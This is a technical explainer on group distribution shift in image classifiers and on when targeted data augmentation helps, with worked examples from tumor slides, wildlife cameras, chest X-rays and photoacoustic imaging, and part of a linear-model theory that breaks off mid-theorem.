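# Group distribution shift and targeted data augmentation: why augmenting subgroups helps and where it fails

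## What group shift and targeted augmentation are

Group distribution shift occurs when the data a machine-learning model trains on and the data it later handles contain different groups of examples, or the same groups in different proportions. For example, suppose developers use slides from three hospitals to train a classifier that marks which patches of a scanned, dyed slice of lymph node contain tumor. If a fourth hospital stains its slides a little differently, the classifier may be less accurate there, even if it is highly accurate at the first three.

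Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) turned this situation into a public test in *WILDS*. Their dataset holds about 450,000 small patches from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training patches. Developers use patches from a fourth to choose between versions of a model, then test the chosen version on patches from the fifth, which look the most distinctive. Earlier work on similar slides suggests that staining is the main difference between the hospitals.

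One remedy is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples, such as the same patch with its colors changed, and keeps their labels. Augmentation is targeted when the developer chooses the alteration to remove a specific misleading difference between groups, which in this case is the stain.

### Groups, domains and shares

A group, or subpopulation, is a set of examples that share an attribute, or an attribute and a label. Images from one scanner form a group, and so do photographs of waterbirds on land. The attribute may also be a patient's sex or a lesion's size in the image. A domain is a source of data with its own characteristics, such as a camera, hospital or microphone.

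Let $P_g$ stand for the distribution of examples inside group $g$. The training data and the data in use are then two mixtures of the same ingredients:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{use}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

The group share $\alpha_g$ is the fraction of the training data that belongs to group $g$, and $\beta_g$ is the corresponding fraction of the data the model is used on. Each set of shares adds up to one. Real shares can be very uneven. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits that researchers use to train hair-color classifiers, *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports shares of 44% for non-blond women, 14% for blond women, 41% for non-blond men and 1% for blond men.

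Under subpopulation shift, the groups stay the same but their shares change, whereas under domain shift the model has to work on domains absent from the training data, so $\alpha_g$ is zero where $\beta_g$ is not. The fourth hospital is an example of domain shift. If it had contributed a few slides to the training set, it would be an example of subpopulation shift. Koh and colleagues treat some of their datasets as hybrids of the two. In one, a model learns land use from satellite images taken before 2013 and has to classify images from 2016 onward, so the later years are new domains. The regions in that dataset also have unequal shares, with far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas.

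The formula assumes that each $P_g$ stays fixed. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) describes a version of CelebA that violates this assumption. No one in the training portraits wears glasses, but every blond man does at test time, so $P_g$ changes for the group "blond men". Splitting the groups by glasses as well as hair and sex would make the formula hold again, but only someone who knew beforehand that glasses would matter could choose that split.

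### Why the worst group stands in for every possible mixture

Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss over the training data, where loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. Write $R_g(f)$ for the expected loss, or risk, of model $f$ on group $g$. Standard training then minimizes $\sum_g \alpha_g R_g(f)$, and a group with a share of 1% has almost no say in the result. When the shares change, the model's overall risk changes by

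$$\sum_g (\beta_g - \alpha_g)\, R_g(f)$$

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) use this identity in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* to show when a shift is harmful. If every group has the same risk, changing the groups' shares leaves overall risk unchanged. If risks differ, overall risk increases by at most the total share that moves between groups times the gap between the highest and lowest group risk, and it increases only when share moves toward groups where the model does worse.

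Developers seldom know the future shares. A cautious developer can look for the model that does best under the least favorable shares, and this search is simpler than it sounds:

$$\min_f \max_{\beta} \sum_g \beta_g R_g(f) = \min_f \max_g R_g(f)$$

The sum on the left is a weighted average of the group risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest when the worst group has a share of one and the others have zero. The worst case over infinitely many mixtures can therefore be found by comparing one number per group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) derives the same step from the fact that a linear program attains its optimum at a vertex. The paper's training method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), minimizes the largest group loss on the training data.

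The objective protects only against shifts to mixtures of the groups on the developer's list. It is also pessimistic, because it prepares for data drawn entirely from the hardest group, and that group may be hard for reasons that training cannot fix, such as blurred images or wrong labels. The objective does not directly help with a domain absent from training, because there are no examples from which to estimate the risk on that domain. Researchers therefore usually report average performance on held-out domains (out-of-domain accuracy) when they study domain shift, and performance on the worst group when they study subpopulation shift.

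### Average and worst-group accuracy in a small example

Suppose that in the training slides, dark-stained tissue is mostly tumor and pale-stained tissue is mostly normal. The figures below are invented, but Kim and colleagues use the same two sets of shares in a simulation.

| Group | Share in training | Share in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tissue, pale stain | 45% | 25% | 98% |
| Tumor, dark stain | 45% | 25% | 96% |
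| Normal tissue, dark stain | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| Tumor, pale stain | 5% | 25% | 60% |

On new data with the same group shares as the training data, average accuracy is 0.45 × 98 + 0.45 × 96 + 0.05 × 70 + 0.05 × 60 = 93.8%. With equal shares, it falls to 81%, although the model and its accuracy within each group are unchanged. Worst-group accuracy is 60% in both cases because it does not depend on the shares. The classifier would be 60% accurate at a laboratory that examined only pale tumor slides.

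*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) calls the plain mean of the group accuracies, here 81%, group-balanced accuracy, and other authors call it adjusted accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is stricter but noisier. A test set of 1,000 patches with the same group shares as the training set would contain only 50 pale tumors, so one patch would change that group's accuracy by two percentage points.

### Four types of shift

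Shares can go wrong in several ways, and a remedy for one need not suit another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, sort them into four basic types. They treat an input $x$ as a combination of core features, which represent the label, and attributes $a$, which do not. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label $y$ into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

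The first factor is the same in training and in use. Problems arise from changes in the second, which concerns the attributes, and the third, which concerns how common each class is.

A spurious correlation is a link between an attribute and the label that holds in the training data but not in later data. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a chest X-ray dataset combines images from a Boston hospital with images from Stanford. About 90% of the pneumonia patients come from Boston and 90% of the healthy ones from Stanford, so a classifier can score well by recognizing the hospital. Kim and colleagues analyze a simplified case with two groups, one where the misleading attribute agrees with the label and one where it disagrees. They prove that under standard training, increasing the majority's share never reduces how much the minority's risk exceeds the majority's. This is because, as that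 share grows, each improvement on the majority lowers the average loss more and each improvement on the minority lowers it less.

Attribute imbalance means that some attribute is rare in the training data without favoring either label. In a second X-ray dataset, the attributes are combinations of race and sex. When groups are defined by both attribute and label, the largest makes up 22.6% of the data and the smallest 2.6%. A model has fewer examples of how disease looks in the rarer patients, even if race and sex don't help predict the diagnosis.

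In class imbalance, some labels are more common than others. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of skin cancer, where benign cases greatly outnumber malignant ones. A model that learns these proportions tends to predict "benign" when an image is ambiguous.

In attribute generalization, a group is absent from training. One of Yang and colleagues' datasets shows 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass, rock and water. They removed every pairing of object and context with fewer than 75 images from the training set and kept it for validation and testing. A model may therefore have to recognize an object in water when its training images showed that object only on grass and rock. This type overlaps with domain shift, since both set $\alpha_g$ to zero.

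Real datasets combine different types of group shift. Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, has three: background correlates with species, one background is more common than the other, and one class is more common than the other. Of its 4,795 training images, 56 show waterbirds on land.

### Three kinds of augmentation on one image

For example, a model might be trained to name the species in photographs from fixed, motion-triggered cameras, and later receive pictures from cameras at other locations. One training camera, in the Kenyan savanna, photographs elephants against nearly the same background every time, so the model can come to associate "elephant" with the position of two particular trees. That position is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but does not predict it in new domains.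 The dry grassland behind the trees also varies from camera to camera, but it still helps at a new location because wild elephants live only in some habitats. Habitat is therefore a robust domain-dependent feature.

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) uses this distinction to formally define three kinds of augmentation by the features each one randomizes.

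Generic augmentation makes label-preserving changes regardless of how groups differ. For example, if every elephant picture from one camera shows the same two trees, a horizontal flip mirrors the trees but doesn't remove them.

Domain-invariant augmentation randomizes everything that differs between domains. One way to do this is to cut out the elephant and paste it onto an empty scene from any training camera, including one in a Guatemalan forest. Both the trees and the savanna then lose their correlation with the label.

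Targeted augmentation randomizes spurious differences between groups and keeps the features that predict the label. For example, Gao and colleagues paste an elephant only onto empty scenes from cameras that have also recorded elephants. This varies the trees in the background but keeps the habitat roughly right. The habitat helps identify the animal, because many animals in these pictures are blurred, distant or half hidden, and the dataset has 182 classes.

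If only one training camera recorded a species, the rule allows only that camera's backgrounds, so the augmentation cannot break the link between the species and those backgrounds.

For tumor slides, the corresponding change is stain color jitter. The method converts a patch from red, green and blue into amounts of dye, chiefly the two standard dyes hematoxylin and eosin, randomly scales and shifts those amounts, and converts the result back. This changes the color but preserves cell shape. Cell shape also differs between hospitals because their patients differ. At two of the three training hospitals, most patients had an earlier stage of breast cancer, while at the third nearly half had a later one. Distorting the cells to make the hospitals look alike would therefore destroy evidence of tumor. Targeted augmentation depends on someone judging correctly, in advance, which differences are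 spurious.

### Changing what examples contain and changing how much they count

Augmentation helps a group by changing the contents of its examples, or of other examples that can stand in for them. Rebalancing changes only how much each example counts. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) studies the two simplest forms of rebalancing, subsampling and reweighting. Suppose the invented table describes 1,000 training patches. Subsampling discards majority examples until each group has 50, for 200 in total. Reweighting keeps all 1,000 and multiplies the loss by 5 in the two rare groups and by about 0.56 in the two common ones, so that each group contributes a quarter of the total. Both methods leave the training set with the same 50 pale tumors.

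Several other methods work through the weights. Group DRO raises the weight of whichever groups currently have the largest loss. Last-layer retraining keeps a trained network's features and refits only its final classifier, usually on balanced data. Developers can also act earlier, when they decide which data to collect, and they need not aim for equal shares. Pan and colleagues show in a mathematical model that quite unequal allocations can perform almost as well as the balanced one.

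The difference matters most for a group absent from training. Reweighting can't help there because there are no examples to weight, whereas an altered or generated image can at least approximate what is missing. When a group is present but rare, either method may help, and experiments can easily confuse their effects. For example, recoloring 400 dark tumor patches to look pale gives the model new content, but it also raises the share of pale tumors from 5% to 45%. A fair test of the new content needs a comparison model trained on the original patches, with pale tumors also making up 45%.

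Study designs differ in how well they separate such causes. An audit of a trained model shows how much accuracy differs between groups but not why. A proof shows what follows if its assumptions hold. An experiment on constructed groups can isolate a cause because the researcher sets each group's share of the data, although Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to synthetic shifts may not carry over to natural ones. Tests on hospitals, cameras or recorders absent from training measure the practical benefit, but often on only a few sites. Experiments with generated images show whether synthetic examples can replace missing real ones. Class-by-class results reveal losses that an average hides, and large comparisons show whether a method's advantage holds across datasets.

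## Audits: how accuracy varies with object size, device, site and camera

Researchers have compared classifiers' accuracy across groups defined by four attributes that often change between training and use: object size, imaging device, hospital and camera location.

### Object size

ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs widely used to train and compare image classifiers, mostly shows objects that are large and near the center. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) found that the boxes annotators had drawn around the objects fill about half of the image on average.

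To test other sizes and positions, they cut each object out along its box, filled the hole with generated background, and pasted the object back at one of three sizes. They placed it in the center or the top right corner, on either its own background or one from a randomly chosen image. These combinations make 12 groups. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-50, a standard image network that scores 80.2% on the unaltered photographs.

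| Object's share of the image | Own background, center | Own background, corner | Random background, center | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 45.8% | 36.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| 14% | 62.2% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
| 25% | 72.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |

Position matters much less than size. For centered objects, swapping the background lowers accuracy by 17 percentage points at the largest size and 34 at the smallest, so predictions depend more on the surroundings as the object shrinks. Small objects are also harder even on the original background, where accuracy falls from 72% to 46%.

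Some backgrounds cause more errors than others. In a second version of the test, Fatima and colleagues pasted objects from ten classes, mostly dog breeds, onto scenes that strongly suggest something else, such as a volleyball game. ResNet-50 misclassified all of the smallest objects placed in corners.

These images are artificial. The rectangular cutouts include some of the original background, and accuracy on even the easiest group is eight points lower than on the unaltered photographs. The table is therefore better evidence of which groups are hard than of how often a model would fail on natural photographs of small objects. A check on less heavily altered photographs gives weak evidence of the same pattern. With the object removed and nothing pasted in, a network could still identify the class more often when that class's objects are usually small and off-center.

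Generic augmentation did not close the gap. One ResNet-50 was trained without augmentation, and another with a recipe that distorts images, erases patches and blends pairs of pictures. The augmented model was more accurate on ordinary photographs (80.3% against 76.1%) but less accurate on corner objects with random backgrounds at every size (36.4% against 46.6% at the largest). The comparison does not show which part of the recipe lowered accuracy on the corner objects.

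Fatima and colleagues then sorted the 12 groups by difficulty. The easy groups have the two larger object sizes on their own backgrounds, the hard groups have the two smaller sizes on random backgrounds, and the other four are medium. To imitate the imbalance in ImageNet, they built a training set in which 320 of the 400 images per class came from the easy groups. They compared several ways of adapting a pretrained ResNet-50.

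| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.4% | 48.5% | 16.5% | 43.5% |
| Standard training | 74.8% | 66.7% | 57.6% | 65.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 72.5% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 66.0% |
| Standard training, equal group shares | 75.1% | 68.5% | 62.2% | 68.6% |

The last row averages the paper's per-group accuracies. Last-layer retraining gained 2.2 points on the hard groups, lost 2.4 on the easy ones and 1.0 on the medium ones, and left the average unchanged. It kept features learned mainly from easy images. Training the whole network on equal shares did better in all three categories. That model probably also had more distinct hard images to learn from, so its advantage may come from the additional images as well as from balance.

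More ordinary training data also helps. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, pasted 614 objects onto nature scenes at sizes from 1% to 100% of the image. They first trained networks on sets of about 1 million to 13 million images, then tuned every network on ImageNet. As the initial training set grew, accuracy became more even across sizes, and it improved most for objects covering 10–20% of the image. However, they had removed scenes that already contained a prominent object, so the result does not show that more data stops networks from relying on a misleading background. In *Corner Cases*, the best of five networks was the only one first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, but its accuracy was still only 15% on the smallest corner objects with random backgrounds.

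An object's apparent size also depends on image processing. Training software usually takes random crops of many sizes, while test software takes one fixed central crop, so the same object can appear at different sizes in training and in use. Djolonga and colleagues found that changing the test resolution substantially raised accuracy on some difficult test sets. Developers should rule out this mismatch before attributing errors to the photographs.

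### Device

Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue emits as it absorbs the light. Doctors can use it to study blood supply and oxygen levels. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four machines of the same commercial model. They then analyzed calf images of 295 people taken with two of the machines, both in use at one hospital in Erlangen, Germany. Of these people, 153 had peripheral artery disease, which narrows the leg arteries, and 142 were healthy.

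A machine leaves traces in its images because the software reconstructs each picture from the signals of 256 sensors, which are never quite alike. One of the two machines had four broken sensors, which produced streaks. On the other, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early, which produced a different pattern of streaks. The first machine also added ring-shaped noise, and skin appeared about 1.6 mm deeper in images from the second. Tests in a water tank showed that the machines also differed in laser energy, sensor noise and the membrane covering the probe. A network can learn any of these patterns if doing so lowers the training loss.

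Bender and colleagues corrected for the broken and early sensors, reduced the noise and aligned the skin depth, then trained a network to identify the machine. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. The network scored 1.0 despite the corrections. On patches of 3 by 3 mm, about 1% of the image, it still scored 0.98 with several laser wavelengths and 0.74 with one.

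A recognizable device harms a disease classifier only when device and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. Bender and colleagues tested this by choosing which people to include. Each training set had 96 people, 48 healthy and 48 diseased, with 48 from each machine. For a moderate correlation, one machine supplied 36 healthy and 12 diseased people and the other supplied the reverse. For a weak correlation, the split was 30 to 18. Their supplement reports the following AUROC values for detecting the disease.

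| Link between machine and disease in training | Test set with a moderate link in the same direction | Test set with no link | Test set with a moderate link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Weak | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Moderate | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

The moderately biased classifier outscores the unbiased one when the test data contain the same link. A developer who held out part of the biased data for testing would therefore choose the worse model. With a complete link in training, AUROC was 1.00 on test data with the same link and 0.00 on data with the link reversed, so the classifier had learned only to identify the machine. The samples are small and the 95% intervals are wide (0.57 to 0.79 around the 0.68 estimate), but the trend is consistent across nine strengths of the link.

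Both machines stood in the same hospital department and the researchers set the link themselves, so this experiment isolates the effect of the device better than a comparison between hospitals could. But it covers only two machines, which were different versions of the model, and two machines of the same version might be harder to tell apart. Bender and colleagues point out, however, that a single machine changes as its sensors age and its software is updated. If a clinic images healthy volunteers one year and patients the next, those changes can become a shortcut too.

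### Site

Hospitals differ in more than their devices. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Two more recent studies cover a range of chest findings. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026) trained a system on images from one Bangkok hospital and tested it at 13 hospitals across Thailand. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested NIH-trained models at Stanford and in Hanoi.

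| Study | Training hospital | AUROC there | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zech and colleagues | NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Zech and colleagues | Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Zech and colleagues | NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |
| Chamveha and colleagues | Siriraj, Bangkok | 0.994 | 0.970 (13 Thai hospitals) |
| Chapagai and colleagues, eight findings | NIH | 0.857 | 0.824 (Stanford) |
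| Chapagai and colleagues, ten findings | NIH | 0.829 | 0.893 (Hanoi) |

Most models did worse at other sites, but the losses varied widely and one result improved. In the 2018 study, three of the five drops were statistically significant. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to detect a modest loss.

Most of the 0.931 in the third row comes from recognizing the hospital, not from a benefit of pooling data. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so in a pooled test set a random positive image usually comes from Mount Sinai and a random negative one usually comes from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, gives an AUROC of 0.861. Within each hospital the pooled model scored 0.805 and 0.733, about the same as the models trained on one hospital alone.

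Zech and colleagues confirmed the explanation by changing only each hospital's prevalence, the fraction of its patients with the disease. They drew 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall prevalence at 5%. When both hospitals had a prevalence of 5%, the model scored 0.739 on new data from the two hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a prevalence of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on new data from the two hospitals and 0.641 on data from Indiana.

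A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a small metal token in the frame to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differ between hospitals. Removing the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, though. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network separated inpatient from emergency X-rays within Mount Sinai without an error, because the two departments used machines from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients, so even a model for a single hospital could use the machine as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

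Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found similar results in four large public datasets from the United States and Spain. Their classifier identified the source of an image almost perfectly, even though they had restricted the data to one viewing direction. They also trained disease classifiers using seven common network designs, and performance fell substantially on datasets other than the one used for training.

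A network can keep a high AUROC at a new hospital and still miss most patients with a condition, because AUROC measures only how well it ranks patients, and a working system also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. When Chapagai and colleagues applied thresholds chosen at NIH to Stanford patients, one network caught 0.8% of those with edema (fluid in the lungs), down from 42.4% at NIH, although its AUROC for edema was still above 0.82. For other findings, the same thresholds caught more patients at Stanford than at NIH. A hospital can correct this kind of error by using a local sample of labeled images to choose a new threshold, without retraining the network.

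The Thai system shows a milder version. It missed 7.6% of cases at the training hospital and 17.8% at the others, averaged over nine conditions. Chamveha and colleagues attribute the change to the threshold and say the ranking was preserved. That is only partly convincing, since the chance of ranking a healthy patient above a sick one rose from 0.6% to 3.0%. The paper also pools the 13 hospitals, so a poor result at one of them would not be visible. Three of the six authors work for the company behind the system.

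Chapagai and colleagues link the improvement in Hanoi to better labels. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, while five radiologists agreed on the labels in Hanoi. When a test label is wrong, a correct prediction counts as an error, so the model looks worse than it is. Rafferty and Rajan give an example from a Boston dataset in which the radiologist wrote that nothing suggested pneumonia, but the software recorded pneumonia. Differences between the images may also explain part of the improvement. The X-rays passed from back to front in all the Hanoi images, but from front to back in 38% of the NIH test images, which is common for patients too ill to stand.

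### Camera location

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gave an early example of the same problem, using photographs from 20 wildlife cameras. The models tested did very well at the locations they had trained on and poorly at new ones. Performance dropped more for identifying the species than for detecting the animal.

A model can use the background as a shortcut, like the two trees behind the elephants in Kenya. A new location changes the background, but it may also have different species, and animals may pass closer to the camera or farther away, which changes their size in the image. The drop in accuracy combines the effects of all these differences. Later experiments on camera locations change the backgrounds in the training images to try to separate some of these effects.

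### Why a gap does not reveal its cause

Hospitals present the same difficulty because device, site, patients and labeling practice usually change together, and accuracy at the new hospital reflects all of them. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines that staff bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software for Mount Sinai also counted a report as positive if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The difference in pneumonia prevalence between the two therefore reflects both sicker patients and looser labels, in unknown proportions.

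Comparisons can mislead in either direction. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a report on a competition in classifying rare chest findings, compares results on Spanish images with those on 79 images from NIH. More than a third of the NIH images showed scoliosis, and the frequencies of other findings also differed between the two sets. The report warns against attributing the performance gap to the hospital alone, partly because its measure, average precision, depends on how common each finding is.

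Heatmaps that highlight the influential parts of an image can suggest that a model relies on a shortcut, but Chapagai and colleagues found that combining them with the model's own confidence barely improved the detection of wrong predictions at a new hospital. For one network, heatmaps concentrated on the chest were associated with correct predictions in Hanoi but weakly associated with wrong ones at NIH.

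Another approach tests whether the images themselves have changed. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, train a classifier to distinguish the images used to validate a medical system from those it now receives. If the classifier beats chance on images it was not trained on, the two sets differ. The test needs no diagnoses or list of groups, which is useful because hospitals often do not record the attributes that matter. But it does not measure whether accuracy has fallen, and the photoacoustic study shows that even a perfectly detectable difference can be harmless when it is unrelated to the disease.

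To find the cause, and so decide whether augmentation is worth trying, researchers have to hold the other factors fixed. They can image the same patients on two machines, have the same radiologists label images from both hospitals, or choose patients so that prevalence is equal, as Zech and colleagues did.

| Cause of the gap | Example | What augmentation could do |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Sensor streaks, side markers, small objects | Vary the feature in training, if this leaves the evidence for the label intact |
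| Patient mix | Outpatients instead of hospital inpatients | Help only where altered images can realistically imitate the missing cases |
| Prevalence | Pneumonia in 34.2% or 1.2% of images | Nothing directly; the hospital has to adjust the threshold or the predicted probabilities |
| Labeling | "Possible pneumonia" counted as positive or not | Nothing; someone has to agree on a definition and relabel the images |

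Prevalence alone can change what an alarm means. Zech and colleagues set the threshold at each hospital to catch 95% of pneumonia cases. With the model trained at Mount Sinai, 48% of the patients flagged there had pneumonia, but at NIH only 1.4% did. Part of the fall came from worse discrimination, since the fraction of patients without pneumonia whom the model correctly cleared dropped from 43% to 18%. If that fraction had stayed at 43%, the share of flagged NIH patients with pneumonia would have been

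$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.012}{0.95 \times 0.012 + 0.57 \times 0.988} \approx 2\%$$

So nearly all of the fall would have happened even if the model had worked as well at NIH as at Mount Sinai. Changing the appearance of the training images could have recovered only the difference between 1.4% and 2%.

Augmentation can still help when prevalence differs between the *training* hospitals. That difference makes a metal token or a scanner's noise useful for predicting disease. If developers vary those features until they no longer reveal the hospital, the shortcut disappears, even though prevalence stays the same. This can be hard to achieve. The photoacoustic corrections removed the most visible traces, but the network still identified every machine. Choosing equal numbers of healthy and diseased people from each machine produced a fair classifier, but required discarding data from a study of only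 295 people.

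## Theory: when randomizing a feature lowers error on new domains

Gao and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out when randomizing a feature lowers error on new domains. In the model, they could set each cause of error separately, which isn't possible at a real hospital. They later tested the model's predictions on wildlife photographs, tumor slides and bird recordings.

### Four types of feature

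In the model, an input combines four types of feature, which differ in whether they vary between domains and whether they help predict the label across the whole population of domains.

| Feature | Varies between domains | Predicts the label | Example in a wildlife photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | No | Yes | The animal's shape |
| Noise | No | No | The direction the animal faces |
| Robust domain-dependent | Yes | Yes | Habitat |
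| Spurious domain-dependent | Yes | No | The position of two trees |

In these terms, generic augmentation redraws only the noise features at random, targeted augmentation the spurious ones, and domain-invariant augmentation both domain-dependent types.

The table describes all domains together. In a small sample of domains, a spurious feature can correlate with the label by chance, and the theory is about the error this causes on new domains.

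### The linear model

To make the problem solvable, Gao and colleagues let the label be a number instead of a class, and let the trained model be a weighted sum of the features. Each domain $d$ has its own average values for the robust and spurious features, drawn from normal distributions with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$:

$$\mu_{\text{rob}}^{(d)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2 I), \qquad \mu_{\text{spu}}^{(d)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2 I)$$

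Individual examples scatter around their domain's averages with variance $\sigma^2$:

$$x_{\text{rob}} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{rob}}^{(d)}, \sigma^2 I), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{spu}}^{(d)}, \sigma^2 I)$$

Object and noise features follow the same distribution, $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, in every domain. The label is

$$y = \beta_{\text{obj}} \cdot x_{\text{obj}} + \beta_{\text{rob}} \cdot \mu_{\text{rob}}^{(d)} + \varepsilon$$

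where $\varepsilon$ is random error that no model can predict. The label depends on the domain's true average, such as the camera's actual habitat, but the model sees only a noisy reading of it in each example. The ratio $\gamma^2 = \tau^2/\sigma^2$ compares the variation between domains with the variation inside one. The theory covers the usual case, $\gamma^2 > 1$, in which examples from one domain resemble each other more than they resemble examples from elsewhere.

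With unlimited examples per domain, the model learns the object features perfectly and ignores the noise features, so all the avoidable error comes from the domain-dependent ones. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights on those features and $\beta$ the true coefficients, which are zero for the spurious ones. The expected squared error on a new domain is

$$R(\theta) = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \tau^2 \lVert\beta - \theta\rVert^2$$

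The middle term is the noise that enters the prediction through the weights. The last term is the error in following how the label changes across domains. The best model balances the two by putting weight $\beta\,\tau^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ on the robust features and none on the spurious ones. Below, "excess risk" means a model's expected squared error minus that of this best model.

### Why more examples from the same domains do not help

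A case with one training domain, one robust feature and one spurious feature shows the mechanism and can be solved by hand from the formulas of Gao and colleagues. Let $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\tau^2 = 10$ and $\beta_{\text{rob}} = 1$, and suppose both features happen to average 3 in the training domain. The robust feature then contributes 3 to the label.

Within this domain, the spurious feature predicts the correct value of 3 as well as the robust feature does. Both features are noisy, so using them together predicts better than using either alone, and standard training gives each a weight of 9/19 ≈ 0.47. The average prediction is then about 2.8, close to the correct 3. In a new domain where the robust feature still averages 3 but the spurious feature averages −3, their contributions cancel and the average prediction is 0.

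Targeted augmentation redraws the spurious feature at random, so it no longer carries information about the domain. The trained model then has a weight of 0.9 on the robust feature and 0 on the spurious one, and its average prediction is 2.7 in both domains. Leaving out $\varepsilon$, its expected squared error on new domains is 0.91, compared with 5.46 for the model trained without augmentation. In the training domain, however, the augmented model does worse (0.90 against 0.47), because the spurious feature is useful there. Choosing between the models with a test set from the training domain would therefore lead to picking the one with higher error on new domains, as in the photoacoustic study.

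Gao and colleagues call this chance correlation the finite-domain effect. It also occurs with many domains if the spurious features have enough dimensions, meaning separate numerical components. Suppose there are 250 training cameras and 500 spurious dimensions. For any list of 250 numbers, one per camera, some weighted sum of the spurious averages reproduces the list exactly. The spurious features can therefore encode each camera's habitat without being truly connected to it. Taking more photographs with the same cameras makes the estimate of this correlation more precise but doesn't remove it. Removing it requires additional cameras or a change to the images.

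### Error with no augmentation or generic augmentation

Let $p_{\text{rob}}$ and $p_{\text{spu}}$ be the numbers of robust and spurious dimensions, and $p_{\text{dom}}$ their sum. All the results contain the constant

$$C = \frac{\tau^2 \gamma^2 \lVert\beta_{\text{rob}}\rVert^2}{1 + \gamma^2}$$

which is the excess risk of a model that ignores the robust features completely. Theorem 1 of Gao and colleagues concerns standard training on $D$ domains, with $D < p_{\text{dom}}$:

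$$\mathbb{E}[\text{excess risk}] \ge C \left(1 - \frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\right)$$

The proof starts from the trained weights, $(\sigma^2 I + M)^{-1} M \beta$, where $M$ is the average of $\mu^{(d)}\mu^{(d)\top}$ over the training domains. The $D$ training domains can vary along at most $D$ independent directions, so they do not differ along the other $p_{\text{dom}} - D$. The model gives those directions no weight, although new domains do vary along them. These directions are equally likely to point anywhere, so on average they contain a fraction $1 - D/p_{\text{dom}}$ of the squared length of $\beta$. The model loses that fraction of $C$.

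Generic augmentation leaves this bound unchanged because it redraws only the noise features. With unlimited data, the model already gives those features zero weight, and the matrix $M$ stays the same, so the trained weights on the domain-dependent features are identical with or without the augmentation.

### Error with targeted and domain-invariant augmentation

Targeted augmentation makes the spurious features independent of the label within the training data, so their weights become zero. The model then has to learn only $p_{\text{rob}}$ dimensions from $D$ domains. Theorem 2 bounds the result from above. For any $r$ between 0 and 1, if

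$$D > \frac{2(p_{\text{rob}}+2)\ln(4Dp_{\text{rob}})}{(1-r)^2}$$

then

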